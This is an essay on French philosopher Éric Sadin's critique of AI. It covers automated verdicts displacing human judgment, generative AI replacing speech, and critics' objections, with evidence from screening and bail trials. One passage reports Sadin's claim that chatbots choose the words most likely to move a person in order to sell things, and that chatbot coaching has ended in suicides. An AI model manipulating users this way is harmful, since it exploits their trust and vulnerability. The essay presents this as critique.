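# Éric Sadin's thesis that AI displaces human judgment and political agency

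## Éric Sadin and the development of his argument since 2013

Éric Sadin is a French writer and philosopher who has published ten critical books on digital technology since 2009. His thesis is that automated systems are taking over decisions that people and societies should make for themselves. He argues that this happens in small, convenient steps, that companies profit from it, and that over time people lose the habit of judging for themselves and the means of settling common affairs through politics. Since ChatGPT launched in late 2022, he has extended the argument to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request, so that it now covers speaking and creating as well as deciding.

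Sadin is an independent essayist who writes for a general readership, and his early work included literary books such as *Tokyo* (2005). According to CCCB Lab's *Éric Sadin*, a short profile from Barcelona's centre for contemporary culture, he teaches and does research in several cities and contributes regularly to Le Monde, Libération, Les Inrockuptibles and Die Zeit. Thomas Sutherland (2025), in *Technocritique and its limits*, repeats Henry Jones and Brian Sudlow's judgement that no critic of Silicon Valley is blunter or appears more often in French news coverage. Sutherland knew of only one earlier substantial discussion of Sadin in English, in Mark Hansen's *Feed-Forward* (2015).

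Sadin's largest foreign readership is in Spanish. The Buenos Aires publisher Caja Negra had four of his books in print by the time Olivera Mazzini (2022) interviewed him in Montevideo, and has since added his books from 2023 and 2025. Fernández Irusta's *Éric Sadin* (2026) covers Sadin's visit to Buenos Aires as the international guest of a colloquium. El Mostrador's *Filósofo francés Éric Sadin dará conferencia gratuita sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026) announced a free lecture at the University of Chile on 9 November.

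Opinion of Sadin is split in France, where Libération (2025) described him as a prophet of doom to some and a clear-sighted whistle-blower to others. Academic readers often accept much of his diagnosis but object to how he presents it. Thibault Le Texier, whom Sutherland quotes, found him "more declamatory than argumentative". Maxime Ouellet (2023), in *Réflexion sur la subjectivité numérique à partir d’Éric Sadin*, agreed with most of what Sadin says about digital individualism but called his prose pretentious and tiring.

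### What he takes from Ellul

Sadin's framework comes from the French thinker Jacques Ellul. In *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954; in English *The Technological Society*), Ellul used *la technique* to mean the pursuit of the most efficient method in every activity, which he saw as a force that shapes society as a whole. In Sutherland's summary, *la technique* builds on its own results and needs no outside direction. It puts means above ends, relies on measurement and calculation, and displaces anything spontaneous or unsystematic. It also stands above morality and politics, which leaves power with technicians and engineers.

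Ellul himself applied the idea to computers in *The Technological System* (1977), where he wrote that people were coming to treat the computer's encoded picture of the world as truer than the world they live in, and that even a ridiculous error did not shake this confidence. His point closely resembles Sadin's later notion of alētheic power (from the Greek for truth or unconcealment), the authority of systems presented as showing how things really are.

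The title of Sadin's 2018 book, *L'Intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle* ("Artificial intelligence, or the stake of the century"), replaces *la technique* in Ellul's title with artificial intelligence. This amounts to claiming that AI is the form in which the general drive for efficiency now reaches everything. But if the same drive has been at work across modern society for generations, it is hard to say that any particular machine started something new.

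Sadin differs from Ellul, his model, in two ways. He does not share the idiosyncratic Protestantism on which Ellul's sociology rested. He also judges technology against a firm ideal of human autonomy, whereas Ellul refused to define human nature or declare any part of it inalienable.

French commentators place both men in *technocritique*, a loose tradition of writers sceptical of technological progress. The engineer and philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy popularised the word in 1975 as the name of a book series, and the label now also covers English-language authors such as Neil Postman, Nicholas Carr and Shoshana Zuboff. Sadin, however, rejected Zuboff's term "surveillance capitalism" in an interview with Ríos (2022). He said that states use surveillance for control, whereas digital companies do not care whether they spy on anyone and want to guide the course of daily life, usually with the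 user's consent. He therefore objects much more to this guidance than to the loss of privacy.

### The books

Sadin's argument began with books on surveillance (2009) and prediction (2011). He treats *L'Humanité augmentée* ("augmented humanity", 2013) as the third part of a trilogy with them, as Rubén Biselli (2018) notes in *La humanidad aumentada*. It is the first full statement of the thesis. The publisher's announcement, L'échappée's *L’humanité augmentée* (2013), gives automated trading as an example of machines that already decide in people's place. Biselli identifies two changes in Sadin's account: self-learning systems reach decisions from knowledge that no person or group could possess, and individuals with smartphones begin to act on a mixture of their own thinking and a processor's output. The power these systems exert adapts to each person and moment instead of imposing the uniformity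 imagined in the dystopias of the 1920s and 1930s, and this helps to explain why so few people resist it.

*La Vie algorithmique* (2015) adds an account of how people come to believe the systems. Sadin describes a new regime of truth, a settled way of deciding what counts as true, based on collecting data, analysing it in real time, detecting correlations and automating interpretation. *La Silicolonisation du monde* (2016) turns to the economic interests behind this regime. Sadin criticizes techno-liberalism, his name for an economy built on profiting from every moment of life through digital systems, and its spread from California across the world. In the same book, he uses the phrase "radical antihumanism" for the view that human judgment is deficient and that machines should correct or replace it.

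That phrase became the subtitle of the 2018 book on AI. The book adds the claim that a system's findings now come with instructions that people are supposed to follow quickly. Sadin compares the resulting order to Hobbes's state and calls it an algorithmic Leviathan, to which people have given up their own reasoning.

Sadin's next two books focus on users. In *L'Ère de l'individu tyran* (2020), Sadin argues that long disappointment with the promises of liberal democracy, combined with devices that give each person a feeling of power, has produced individuals who recognise no authority except their own perception, and a society without common ground. He told Ríos that after years of criticising the industry, he had wanted to study what constant use does to the mind. *Faire sécession* (2021), the practical sequel, argues for refusal and for self-governing collectives supported by public funds.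 Ouellet was not persuaded, and asked how people who have already seceded from society could rebuild it.

*La Vie spectrale* (2023) is about life lived through screens. In the Spanish edition, *La vida espectral*, Sadin (2024) compares apps and digital assistants to the ghost in *Hamlet*, as voices that seem to know more than the listener and prompt him to act. One chapter already covers the "generative turn" of AI.

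*Le Désert de nous-mêmes* ("the desert of ourselves") followed in October 2025, with a Spanish edition in 2026. L'échappée counts it as his tenth essay on the subject in *Penser à temps* (2025), the announcement of a companion volume of articles and interviews. The publisher's sheet for the book, L'échappée's *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (2025), lists three consequences of generative AI: a standardised pseudo-language that will become dominant, images whose origin nobody can know, and the automation of skilled work in services and culture. Sadin (2026) opens *El desierto de nosotros mismos* with a fable in which nightingales are offered machines that will compose their songs for them, and nearly all accept at once and with delight.

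The fable shows how Sadin's view of who is to blame has changed. In 2016 he blamed companies and the governments that welcomed them. In 2025 he still blames the engineers, but he also blames the hundreds of millions of people who rushed to use ChatGPT. He traces their behaviour to two centuries in which, he argues, workers and then consumers gave up their faculties, first to survive and later in exchange for comfort. He has also grown more pessimistic. In a passage of the 2018 book that Sutherland quotes, he was confident that no movement contemptuous of human freedom had ever advanced for good without meeting resistance. In 2025 he writes that once people begin to shed some of their attributes, the process can be reversed only at the margins and through fierce effort.

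The core of Sadin's argument has barely changed since 2013. He argues that the harm comes from delegating human judgment to technology, and that the remedy is for people to insist on using their own capacities.

### From the end of politics to a redefined human being

The largest shift in Sadin's argument concerns what AI damages. Sébastien Navarro pointed it out in January 2026 in *L'IA et les chimpanzés du futur*, his review of Sadin's latest book for À contretemps. Navarro recalls that in 2018 Sadin held that AI was not an "anthropological rupture", a break in what human beings are, but that it helped organise the end of politics by stopping deliberation before it could begin. Sadin's explanation was partly psychological, in that AI offers relief from the anxiety of constantly having to choose, doubt and risk error in an uncertain life. Seven years later, he writes of an "anthropological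 redefinition" that is already under way.

Sadin's 2025 claim includes his 2018 claim and describes a more basic loss. Suppose a town council adopts whatever a planning system recommends. Its members have stopped deliberating, which is the loss described in 2018, but they could still argue about the plan if they chose to. Now suppose the same members have for years let a machine draft their letters, speeches and objections. If Sadin is right that forming sentences in one's own name is a condition of thought and freedom, they have become less able to argue, and formally restoring the debate would not bring that ability back. The new book remains political, since total power, his term for the political force of systems that inspire people's acts, thoughts, words and relations, is central to it. The phrase was already a chapter title in 2020, as the contents page in Sadin (2022), *La era del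 individuo tirano*, confirms.

Sadin's political and anthropological arguments overlap, however, and cannot be neatly assigned to 2018 and 2025. His 2011 book already had "the anthropological rupture" in its subtitle. Biselli found both ideas side by side in 2013: a mutation of the human being, and an "exit" of the political from its usual field. In 2025 L'échappée used the same phrase as the 2011 subtitle, advertising the new book as an analysis of the "anthropological rupture" now at work. The 2018 denial may also be weaker than Navarro's short quotation suggests, since Sutherland quotes Sadin warning in the same book of the rapid eradication of "the principles upon which we are founded". The main change in 2025 is his basis for the claim. He had inferred a change in human beings from the fact that machines guided their actions, and he now infers it from the fact that machines write and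 compose for them.

### Too many turning points

This history is relevant to Sutherland's objection that Sadin keeps identifying origins and tipping points. Sutherland writes that phrases such as "never before in history" turn up so often, about such different things, that the reader can no longer tell what is distinctive about the present. He traces the habit to Sadin's standard of full human autonomy. No society has ever achieved it, so any technology can serve as the latest obstacle to it.

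Sutherland concentrated on the four books from 2013 to 2018, but the later ones support his reading. In the 2020 book, Sadin dates the start of a new historical sequence to 28 November 2010, when five newspapers published the WikiLeaks documents, and to the rise of Facebook's founder in the same year. In 2022 he told Ríos that the essential moment was the early 2010s, when systems began to interpret behaviour and make suggestions, but also that the world was living through a "civilisational rupture" after the pandemic. In *La Vie spectrale*, he calls 9 January 2007, the day Steve Jobs presented the iPhone, one of the key days in the history of humanity. In *Le Désert de nous-mêmes*, the turning point is 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT was released.

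The last two dates are hard to reconcile. In an interview, Perfil's *Éric Sadin* (2026), he recalled sleeping badly on the night of ChatGPT's launch because he understood at once that a change rarely seen in human history was under way. Yet he was still working on the introduction to *La Vie spectrale* the following year (a footnote in the Spanish edition cites a newspaper article of August 2023), and that introduction gives the most prominent place to the iPhone. He had noticed generative AI, which is in the book's subtitle, but had not yet made it the turning point in his account.

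Sadin could reply that the dates mark different things: the smartphone brought continuous guidance, social networks a new sense of personal authority, and ChatGPT the production of language. They would then be steps in one long process of delegation, which is how he often tells the story. He told Libération that technology had taken on material operations for two centuries, then cognitive ones, and had now reached the intellectual and creative faculties. But steps in a long process are not ruptures, and if losses have been irreversible since the Industrial Revolution, as Sadin says, he needs a further reason to treat the newest one as the emergency.

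Of the dates Sadin gives, 2022 is the strongest candidate for more than another step, because the kind of task changed as well as the technology's reach. A recommendation system tells a person what to do, whereas a chatbot writes the words that the person then signs. Sadin partly anticipated this change in 2018, when he predicted that chatbots and virtual assistants would become almost the only interface between people and reality, a forecast Sutherland considers increasingly plausible. Sutherland's objection therefore weakens Sadin's rhetoric but does not refute the 2025 thesis, which remains a hypothesis. People now hand a new kind of task to machines, but the further claim that doing so remakes them requires evidence about those people, which a launch date cannot provide.

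## How automated verdicts take the place of personal judgment

In his books of 2015 and 2018, well before ChatGPT launched, Sadin described how people stop deciding for themselves. In his account, the process starts when a device collects data about a person and ends when someone acts on the result.

### From data to instruction

Four operations underlie Sadin's regime of truth: gathering, real-time analysis, correlation and automated interpretation. Sutherland's translation uses the term "cardinal axioms" for them, but they are more like stages in a process than axioms in the logical sense.

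People supply some of the data knowingly, when they make calls, browse or pay by card. Cameras, phones and wristbands record the rest without anyone noticing. *Por uma teoria ética da técnica* (Vidal Junior, 2015), a review of the book, describes its opening scene, an ordinary day in which a face-recognition camera admits a man to his workplace and takes his temperature. Measurements taken for one purpose can also be used for others. Combined with large databases, for example, such temperature readings could be used to warn health authorities or drug companies of a flu epidemic before it breaks out.

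Searching for correlations changes what counts as knowledge. A scientist traditionally proposes an explanation, derives consequences from it and checks them. Software that searches for correlations doesn't need to start with an explanation. It goes through more data than any person could read and finds patterns that nobody had thought to look for. A lender using this method can refuse an applicant because people with similar records have defaulted, without knowing why they defaulted. Sadin thinks this displaces historical and sociological explanation, since the past now serves only as data for intercepting risky behaviour.

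In his 2018 book, Sadin adds the claim that computers, which used to store, index and retrieve information, have since about 2010 also taken on the work of an expert who assesses a situation and reports what is really going on. He calls this alētheic power. It depends on the standing of the assessments, whatever their quality, and Sadin does not say that they are correct. In an article for the Argentine newspaper Página/12, he stresses that people give the systems this role (Sadin, 2018).

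In an interview with Carmona (2020), Sadin explained why people act on automated verdicts by distinguishing exactness from truth. An exact result reproduces a supposedly objective state of affairs, while a truth, as he uses the word, also carries a demand that people act in accordance with it. In another interview, republished in Portuguese by IHU Unisinos (2020), he drew a parallel with religion, whose truth consists of dogmas that believers are expected to obey. He calls the arrival of technology with this power of command the "injunctive turn" and considers it unique in history.

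The claim that automated verdicts replace personal judgment is the weakest step in Sadin's argument. Suppose a bank's software puts an applicant's risk of default at 8%, and the bank refuses the loan. Somebody at the bank decided that 8% was too high, and a bank more willing to take risks would lend on the same figure. Judgment has moved to whoever sets the cut-off, where it is harder to see. Sadin half concedes this when he says that employees bow to a truth defined by economic interests. If so, the company gives the order, and the machine's reputation for truth mainly helps the company avoid an argument about it.

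In a passage of the 2018 book that Sutherland translates, Sadin writes that the systems push people to act as quickly as possible, "delegitimizing the specific time of human examination". When an answer is available immediately, a person who wants to think it over looks slow or obstructive. Sadin uses the term *kairos* power, from the Greek for the right moment, for the industry's ambition to stay at people's side and intervene whenever an occasion arises. Pizarro Contreras (2021), in *La filosofía de la técnica de Éric Sadin*, illustrates this with YouTube. When a viewer rates a suggestion badly, the system corrects the next ones, so over time the viewer has fewer occasions to disagree.

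### From suggestion to command

Sadin thinks automated systems put different degrees of pressure on people. His 2018 article distinguishes incitement, as when a digital assistant recommends a diet; prescription, as when a bank grants or refuses a loan; and coercion, as when a system dictates a worker's movements. He repeated the scale to Jardinet (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, with a sports-coaching app at the mild end. He gives the fullest version in the interview republished by IHU Unisinos, where he calls the middle degree "imperative".

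Sadin dates the mild degree of automated judgment to the smartphone and its location-based apps. His standard example is Waze, which picks a driver's route. Another is L'Oréal's connected mirrors, which analyse a face and recommend a product or a rest in the mountains. The middle degree includes software that interviews job candidates and picks the best of four or five, and the automated pricing of insurance and credit. His example of the hard degree is Amazon's warehouses, where employees take orders from signals instead of a boss. He complained that people talk endlessly about the jobs AI will destroy and very little about this way of managing the jobs that remain.

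The scale is useful, but the cases on it differ in kind. A driver follows Waze because she trusts it, and she can turn off the route whenever she likes. A man whose bank refuses him a loan goes without it even if he thinks the score is nonsense. The warehouse worker obeys because his employer can dismiss him. Alētheic power explains the driver's behavior well but hardly explains the warehouse worker's, since ordinary economic power would make him obey even if nobody believed in the machine. For loans and hiring, the belief that matters is that of the loan officer or recruiter, who receives the recommendation and could in principle reject it.

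Sadin told Jardinet that decision aids had already become decision-makers, that "human-machine complementarity" was a fable, and that human evaluation would become more marginal as automated expertise advanced. He was more careful a year later in an El País interview with Cortes (2020), where he accepted that people and machines did complement each other for the moment, but said that everything would be different in five years.

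### A job application from start to finish

The same interview opens with a case that Sadin uses to introduce his 2018 book. A woman applies for a job through the recruitment platform Pymetrics. She has to tap her phone screen when a red dot appears, sing a tune and spell out the alphabet without stumbling, while an animated penguin asks the questions. She neither sees nor hears another person. Shortly afterwards, her phone displays a message that she is not suitable for the next round.

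The app measures a candidate's taps and voice as she produces them. Pizarro Contreras describes selection software of this kind as searching very large databases of employees for people who fit a set profile. The comparison produces an interpretation, "not suitable", and she is excluded without any further step.

Software removes human judgment when it assigns a meaning to a measurement. Sadin asks what happens to a candidate who stammers but could do the job just as well, or to one who answers slowly because she thinks before she speaks. An interviewer might notice the reason for the delay and weigh it, but a program that records only the delay cannot. This step also removes doubt, because the message doesn't show whether she failed narrowly or by a wide margin, or how far the test can be trusted. Nobody is responsible in the end either, because the recruiter has not read the file and nobody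 at the company has formed a view of her that they could be asked to defend. Sadin told Jardinet that automated administration appeals to its supporters precisely because nobody signs its decisions.

Sadin grants that the employer saves time. He says less about how the woman would have fared with a human interviewer, who might also have held her stammer against her, without leaving a record for anyone to check. He accepts that biased systems can discriminate, but fairness is not his main concern. He argues that even an unbiased system would do the harm he has in mind, because it would still replace someone's judgment. Many candidates would probably disagree and prefer a fair automated score to an interview with someone who treats them unfairly.

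Hiring also fits the claim about speed badly. The employer could wait a day while someone read the file, but chooses not to because reading files costs money. Speed matters more for a driver approaching a junction or a warehouse worker using a scanner.

### What Sadin measures the systems against

A reader can accept every step so far and still ask what is wrong with it. Alejandro Ramírez Figueroa raises this question in *La inteligencia artificial o el desafío del siglo*, a largely sympathetic review of the 2018 book. He writes that help is welcome, but that control and the replacement of the human do not seem to be.

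Sadin answers with a form of humanism. In the 2016 book he lists its founding principles as autonomy of judgment, free choice, the responsibility that goes with them, and the right of societies to decide their future together. He adds finitude, the limits of what any person can know. He complains that Silicon Valley treats hesitation, doubt and errors of judgment as defects to repair, whereas he thinks they are part of what makes someone a free subject. In his view, reality always exceeds what anyone can calculate, so a person who never doubts has stopped paying attention to it. *El desierto de nosotros mismos* calls defending and celebrating our capacity to act the foremost of our forgotten moral duties.

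Sadin calls the opposite outlook "radical antihumanism" and attributes it to engineers and companies who believe in human beings but regard them as faulty equipment. He says they also want a generalised utilitarianism, in which every situation becomes something to optimise. This outlook has little to do with the antihumanism of philosophers such as Michel Foucault, who doubted that the sovereign human subject was more than a passing historical idea.

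Sadin's defence of error is most convincing where people bear the consequences of their own mistakes. A driver who ignores Waze and takes the slow road loses twenty minutes. But when a doctor misreads a scan, the harm falls on the patient, who has little reason to value the doctor's human limits.

Sutherland objects that no society has ever achieved full autonomy, which counts against both Sadin's many turning points and his use of full autonomy as a standard. If every technology fails that standard, the merits and drawbacks of a particular system no longer matter. Sutherland argues that this leaves a kind of asceticism, in which people forever try to purify themselves of technical influences and never succeed. He adds that Sadin treats judgment as an inborn faculty that machines invade, when people acquire it through techniques such as reading, writing and scholarly method. A critic who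 cannot account for those techniques will struggle to explain why some activities should stay in human hands and others need not.

Sutherland points out in a note that Sadin himself, in his 2009 book on surveillance, mocked the "naivety" of accounts that "always appeal to 'the human'" as a metaphysical essence that history has corrupted and that people must recover. Sadin's examples were Plato, Rousseau, Heidegger and Debord. Sutherland thinks Sadin's later books make the same appeal, and the evidence he quotes supports him. In 2015, for example, Sadin wrote of fundamental aspects of human beings that are inalienable and need protection in all circumstances.

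Yet the same 2015 book contains a better standard. Vidal Junior reports that Sadin bases his ethics on Spinoza, the seventeenth-century philosopher who judged things by whether they increase or diminish a being's power to act. By this standard, the critic asks whether a technology leaves individuals and groups able to do more or less than before. The answer is a matter of degree, so a technology does not fail merely because its users are not perfectly free.

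Other passages suggest that Sadin accepts some technologies. In *El desierto de nosotros mismos* he contrasts the worker who used tools, sometimes almost as part of his own body, with the worker who merely keeps a system running. He told Página/12 that 1970s factory automation at least had a good purpose where it took over dangerous jobs. He describes his own book, a manufactured object, as a tool for determining oneself better. Pizarro Contreras quotes him in 2013 as wanting to make room for an open and dynamic relationship with intelligent technology, not to neutralise or annihilate it.

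This reply answers Sutherland's main point, but if the measure is people's power to act, delegation does no harm in itself, and Sadin has to show case by case that it leaves people able to do less. A route planner may weaken a driver's sense of direction but also let a nervous driver reach places she would never have tried to find. Early treatment for cancer gives a woman years in which to use all her other capacities. Sadin rarely weighs such gains against the losses. He also doesn't resolve a difficulty raised by Pizarro Contreras, that he prizes autonomy while describing humans as a species with a lasting passion for its own comfort. If people freely choose to be relieved of decisions, it is unclear on whose behalf he objects.

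### Radiologists and a bail judge

Medicine is a good test of Sadin's account because he made a specific claim about it. He told Cortes that medicine would not gain most from diagnostic systems, and that the pandemic had shown it needed beds, space and equipment instead. A large Swedish trial counts against this claim. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the ordinary kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software scored each image for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most of the images and two read those with the highest scores.

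Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, though this difference could be due to chance. No woman in the trial received a verdict from software alone. By the Spinozist standard this is a gain, and it came from combining human and machine, which Sadin had called a fable.

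The design nevertheless supports Sadin in one respect, because the software decided how many people would look at each image. Interim results had shown a 44% fall in the radiologists' reading workload, and most women no longer got a second human opinion because of the software's score. This happened because the results were good, and it is a limited version of what Sadin predicted, with automated expertise improving and human evaluation shrinking.

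The trial's headline figures do not show how often radiologists dismissed what the software had marked, or whether they would read scans less well without the software after ten years of using it. Sadin also worries that a system able to diagnose can also prescribe, which would give drug companies a reason to pay for a place in its recommendations. The figures do not address that concern.

A court experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, measures deference more directly. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 cases in which a judge decided whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the court gave the judge a risk score, calculated from the person's age and criminal history, along with a recommendation. It withheld both in the other cases. The researchers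 could therefore compare the judge's decisions with the recommendation even when the judge had not seen it.

The judge decided against the recommendation in just under 25% of the cases where it was shown. Most of the agreement in the other 75% was probably not obedience, since the judge's decisions also matched the recommendation about 70% of the time when it was not shown. Showing it therefore raised agreement by between five and six percentage points. It did not make the decisions more accurate, and the researchers found that relying on the score alone would have made them worse.

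A judge who departs from a quarter of the recommendations is still exercising judgment. The advice had some influence, as Sadin would expect, but it did not improve the outcome, and that combination should worry people most. Still, the effect was modest, which is hard to reconcile with Sadin's 2019 claim that decision aids had already become decision-makers.

The conditions favoured independent judgment, though. The judge was legally responsible for the decision, made it in a hearing and had other information about the case. The score was also simple, calculated once from records, with none of the real-time analysis or self-correction that Sadin describes. The court cases date from 2017 to 2019, and the Swedish women were screened in 2021 and 2022, so neither trial can test his forecast that complementarity would look different by 2025. A loan officer with many files to clear in a short time,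 using a much stronger system, might overrule it far less often.

In both trials, a person could also disagree with the automated verdict. No one could do that for the woman who sang to the penguin, because the employer had not assigned anyone to read her file. To find out how common her situation is, researchers would have to count the hiring and lending decisions made without human review.

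## How generative AI extends the argument from deciding to speaking

A driver who follows Waze, or a judge who reads a risk score, still has to put his opinion of the advice into his own words. Sadin treats the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a turning point because people can now delegate the wording to a machine as well. In *El desierto de nosotros mismos*, he calls this the "intellectual and creative turn" of technology. He means the phrase literally, because systems can now carry out tasks that previously required people's intellectual and creative faculties. The most basic of these faculties, for him, is the ability to express oneself in one's own name.

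ChatGPT came out while Sadin was writing *La Vie spectrale*. He told Sarchman (2024), in an interview for the Argentine magazine Revista Ñ, that he had planned the book as a study of life moving onto screens during the pandemic and of Facebook's renaming as Meta, and then had to rework it. The finished book contains the beginnings of his later argument. Ramos Castro (2024), reviewing it for the Mexican journal Devenires, highlights the idea of "generalised promptism", the habit of reducing complicated human problems to the kind of instruction people type into ChatGPT.

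### Probability and association

Sadin starts with how these systems produce text. He told Libération that the AI follows each word with the one that has most often come after it in past usage. He gave Sarchman the example of WhatsApp, which suggests "evening" or "afternoon" after someone types "I'll see you this". Such a system tends to repeat what people have already said, so he describes its output as reproduction and denies that it is fully new.

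Sadin argues that people speak by association. They share a grammar and a stock of symbols, but each person also draws on memories, childhood learning and reading, and connects thoughts differently. Nobody knows exactly what they will say a moment from now. Sadin calls this an "indeterminist" relation to language and thinks a speaker's individuality and freedom depend on it.

He then connects language to judgment, arguing that writing helps to form thought, so people who give it up lose a way of developing ideas as well as presenting them. Suppose a woman drafting a letter of complaint discovers halfway through that she cannot say what the company did wrong, and has to think again. If a chatbot drafts the letter, she may never notice the gap. Sadin expects the next generations to lose the ability to speak in the first person. He thinks freedom and plurality will suffer as well, presumably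 because people who take their sentences from the same source have less to tell one another.

Sadin calls this machine-made language *thanatologos*, from the Greek for death and for speech or reason. It is dead in the sense that it consists of past usage, and no speaker is working out what they mean. He predicts that it will surround people's daily exchanges and eventually fill their thought and imagination too.

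Sadin overstates the contrast between machine and human speech. Chatbots usually choose among likely words with some randomness, so the same request can produce different answers, and their engineers cannot predict the next sentence. WhatsApp can guess "evening" only because people are often predictable. A better distinction is who is responsible for the words. A woman who writes in her own name draws on her own life, and other people can hold her to what she writes.

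The step from writing to judgment doesn't depend on the contrast. Someone who never drafts her own letters gets no practice, whether the machine writes clichés or excellent prose, and excellent prose would probably tempt her to delegate more. This is the strongest part of Sadin's argument, but he supports it mainly with reports from schools, where he says teachers no longer understand their mission and crowds of pupils have given up writing. Besonías (2026), a Spanish blogger who teaches teenagers, disagrees. He writes in *Leyendo a Sadin. Segundo round* that pupils who were dazed by their phones a few hours earlier wake up and use their skills when a lesson motivates them. Both men rely on impressions. A proper test would compare how well pupils argue a case unaided after several years of either delegating their writing or doing it themselves.

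### Machines that speak for people and to them

Sadin extends the point to images. Since anyone can now produce a convincing picture from a short instruction, he expects people to lose track of where images come from, and he thinks a society needs shared points of reference as much as shared principles. Sarchman objected that news organisations had refused to publish a doctored photograph of Kate Middleton. Sadin replied that within two years anyone shown a photograph would ask whether to believe it. He also expects people to generate films, novels and music to their own taste. He thinks this would reverse the point of art, which he takes to be an interest in someone else's way of seeing.

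Sadin calls the business built on this "linguistic capitalism." Companies sell subscriptions to machines that speak in people's place. They also want machines that speak to people continuously and intimately, mainly to get them to buy things. Sadin told Libération that a chatbot can interpret how a person expresses himself and then choose the words most likely to touch him. This adds to alētheic power, since the advice now comes in language fitted to the listener. He points out that people already use chatbots as psychological coaches, and says that some of these relationships have ended in suicide.

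Ramos Castro fairly complains that such labels are unclear. In *La Vie spectrale* alone, Sadin writes of a capitalism of "devouring", of "the fixation of bodies" and of "hyperpersonalisation", and Ramos Castro cannot tell whether these are several phenomena or one in several forms. Linguistic capitalism is at least more definite, because it refers to two specific sources of income and includes a testable prediction about influence.

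Sadin uses "anhumanity" to describe a condition in which human beings intervene less and less. The term connects his older argument about decisions to his newer one about language. He says that some systems already organise the course of events and others now take over people's most fundamental faculties, so he asks what role on Earth will be left for human beings. Anhumanity doesn't imply cruelty, and people could live in it quite comfortably.

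### Two centuries of consent

Comfort is also central to Sadin's explanation of why hundreds of millions of people took up ChatGPT so gladly. He thinks two developments since the late eighteenth century had prepared them for it. One is utilitarianism, the doctrine of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, which he summarises as the view that whatever benefits most people is justified, regardless of its other effects. He says that with industrial machinery and mass commerce, this view became common sense in modern societies and people stopped noticing it. He told Sarchman that people find ChatGPT brilliant because it is practical and do not look at its consequences.

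This is a poor account of utilitarianism, the view that actions should be judged by all their consequences. Mill is also an odd opponent for Sadin, because he argued something very close to Sadin's own view in *On Liberty* (1859): people exercise their judgment only when they make choices, and someone who just follows custom gets no practice. Sadin's real target is the preference for convenience, and he could drop the philosophers from his history without losing much.

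The other development is what he calls dispossession. Sadin says that before the steam engine, workers used their minds and hands on many tasks, often in small communities whose members depended on one another. The factory then reduced them to keeping a system running. Sadin credits Karl Marx with noticing the resulting alienation, and William Morris, the English designer and socialist, with seeing most clearly that people needed to keep developing their talents. At first workers put up with the loss because they had to eat. From the early twentieth century they also got better housing, higher pay and paid holidays, and Sadin thinks they came to accept the loss in exchange. The internet made it even easier to accept, because clicking and choosing gave people a feeling of autonomy while they sat in front of a screen much as they had sat in front of the television.

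Sadin regards the loss as irreversible for nearly everyone, but the history of writing is a serious counterexample. Most people in 1800 could not read or write. Mass schooling gave most families the ability he now most wants to protect, and did so in the industrial age, over the same two centuries in which he sees a steady loss of faculties.

Sébastien Navarro, in an otherwise admiring review for À contretemps, makes the related objection that Sadin sometimes idealises a "humanist" past before the machine. The old French school passed on knowledge and trained critical minds, Navarro writes, but it also drilled and beat children and taught them to see inequality as natural. Some teachers of the Third Republic had pupils carry rulers as pretend rifles to instil patriotism. Sadin could answer that he dates the damage to the first factories and doesn't want to return to 1900, and that even a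 harsh school made its pupils write. But his standard is speech in one's own name, which such schools did little to encourage.

Besonías objects that Sadin forgets the gains in medicine, food and working conditions. He writes that if Sadin had been raised in a poor family without that progress, Sadin might now be working twelve hours a day in a mine, with no public platform for criticising technology. Sadin's text contains only a partial answer. He lists some material gains, but he treats them as compensation for lost faculties and never considers that they might have enlarged those faculties. For example, a miner's daughter who stays healthy and goes to university can write and do other things that her father could not.

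Besonías also accuses Sadin of portraying people as passive victims. This criticism is less fair, since the nightingales in Sadin's fable rush to the machines voluntarily, and he calls the public's indifference culpable. Sadin also anticipates Besonías's argument that tools free the mind for other things. The birds in the fable make the same claim about their new machines, but no one ever finds out what those other things are.

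### What the models can invent

Sadin's description of how models choose words would fit a very simple program that used only the previous word and a table of what usually follows it. Such a program might continue "seven times eight is" with "a" or "the", which may well be the most common words after "is" in ordinary English. A current model will continue it with "56", because it calculates its probabilities from all the preceding text. It couldn't rely on a table of past usage, since most longer passages have never occurred before.

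Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across a vast amount of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers to reduce its errors. To predict well on passages it wasn't trained on, the model has to pick up regularities of grammar, fact and reasoning. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings. They also give it problems whose solutions a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming, and reinforce whatever led to a correct result, however rare it is in human writing. The model still produces text piece by piece from probabilities, as Sadin says, but those probabilities no longer simply reflect what people have said most often.

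Mathematics is a hard test of whether such a system can do more than repeat. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by its AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, getting even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does is as hard as solving the problem exactly. Lean, a program that checks each logical step, has certified the proof.

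Dana Moshkovitz, the wife of computer scientist Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She wrote to him that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". Researchers use such codes, which represent information with built-in redundancy, to show that problems are hard. She added that this one was neither the "long code" nor the "short code" familiar in her field. If a leading specialist does not recognise the central construction, the system did not get it by repeating the most common techniques in the literature.

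Moshkovitz also found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI's help to read it, and said that many of its citations were irrelevant. Sadin had predicted standardised language with nothing new in it, but this paper's idea was new and its writing was messy. His claim may still hold for everyday prose. A system that can invent a code may write much the same letter of condolence for thousands of people, and only comparing many such letters would show how alike they are.

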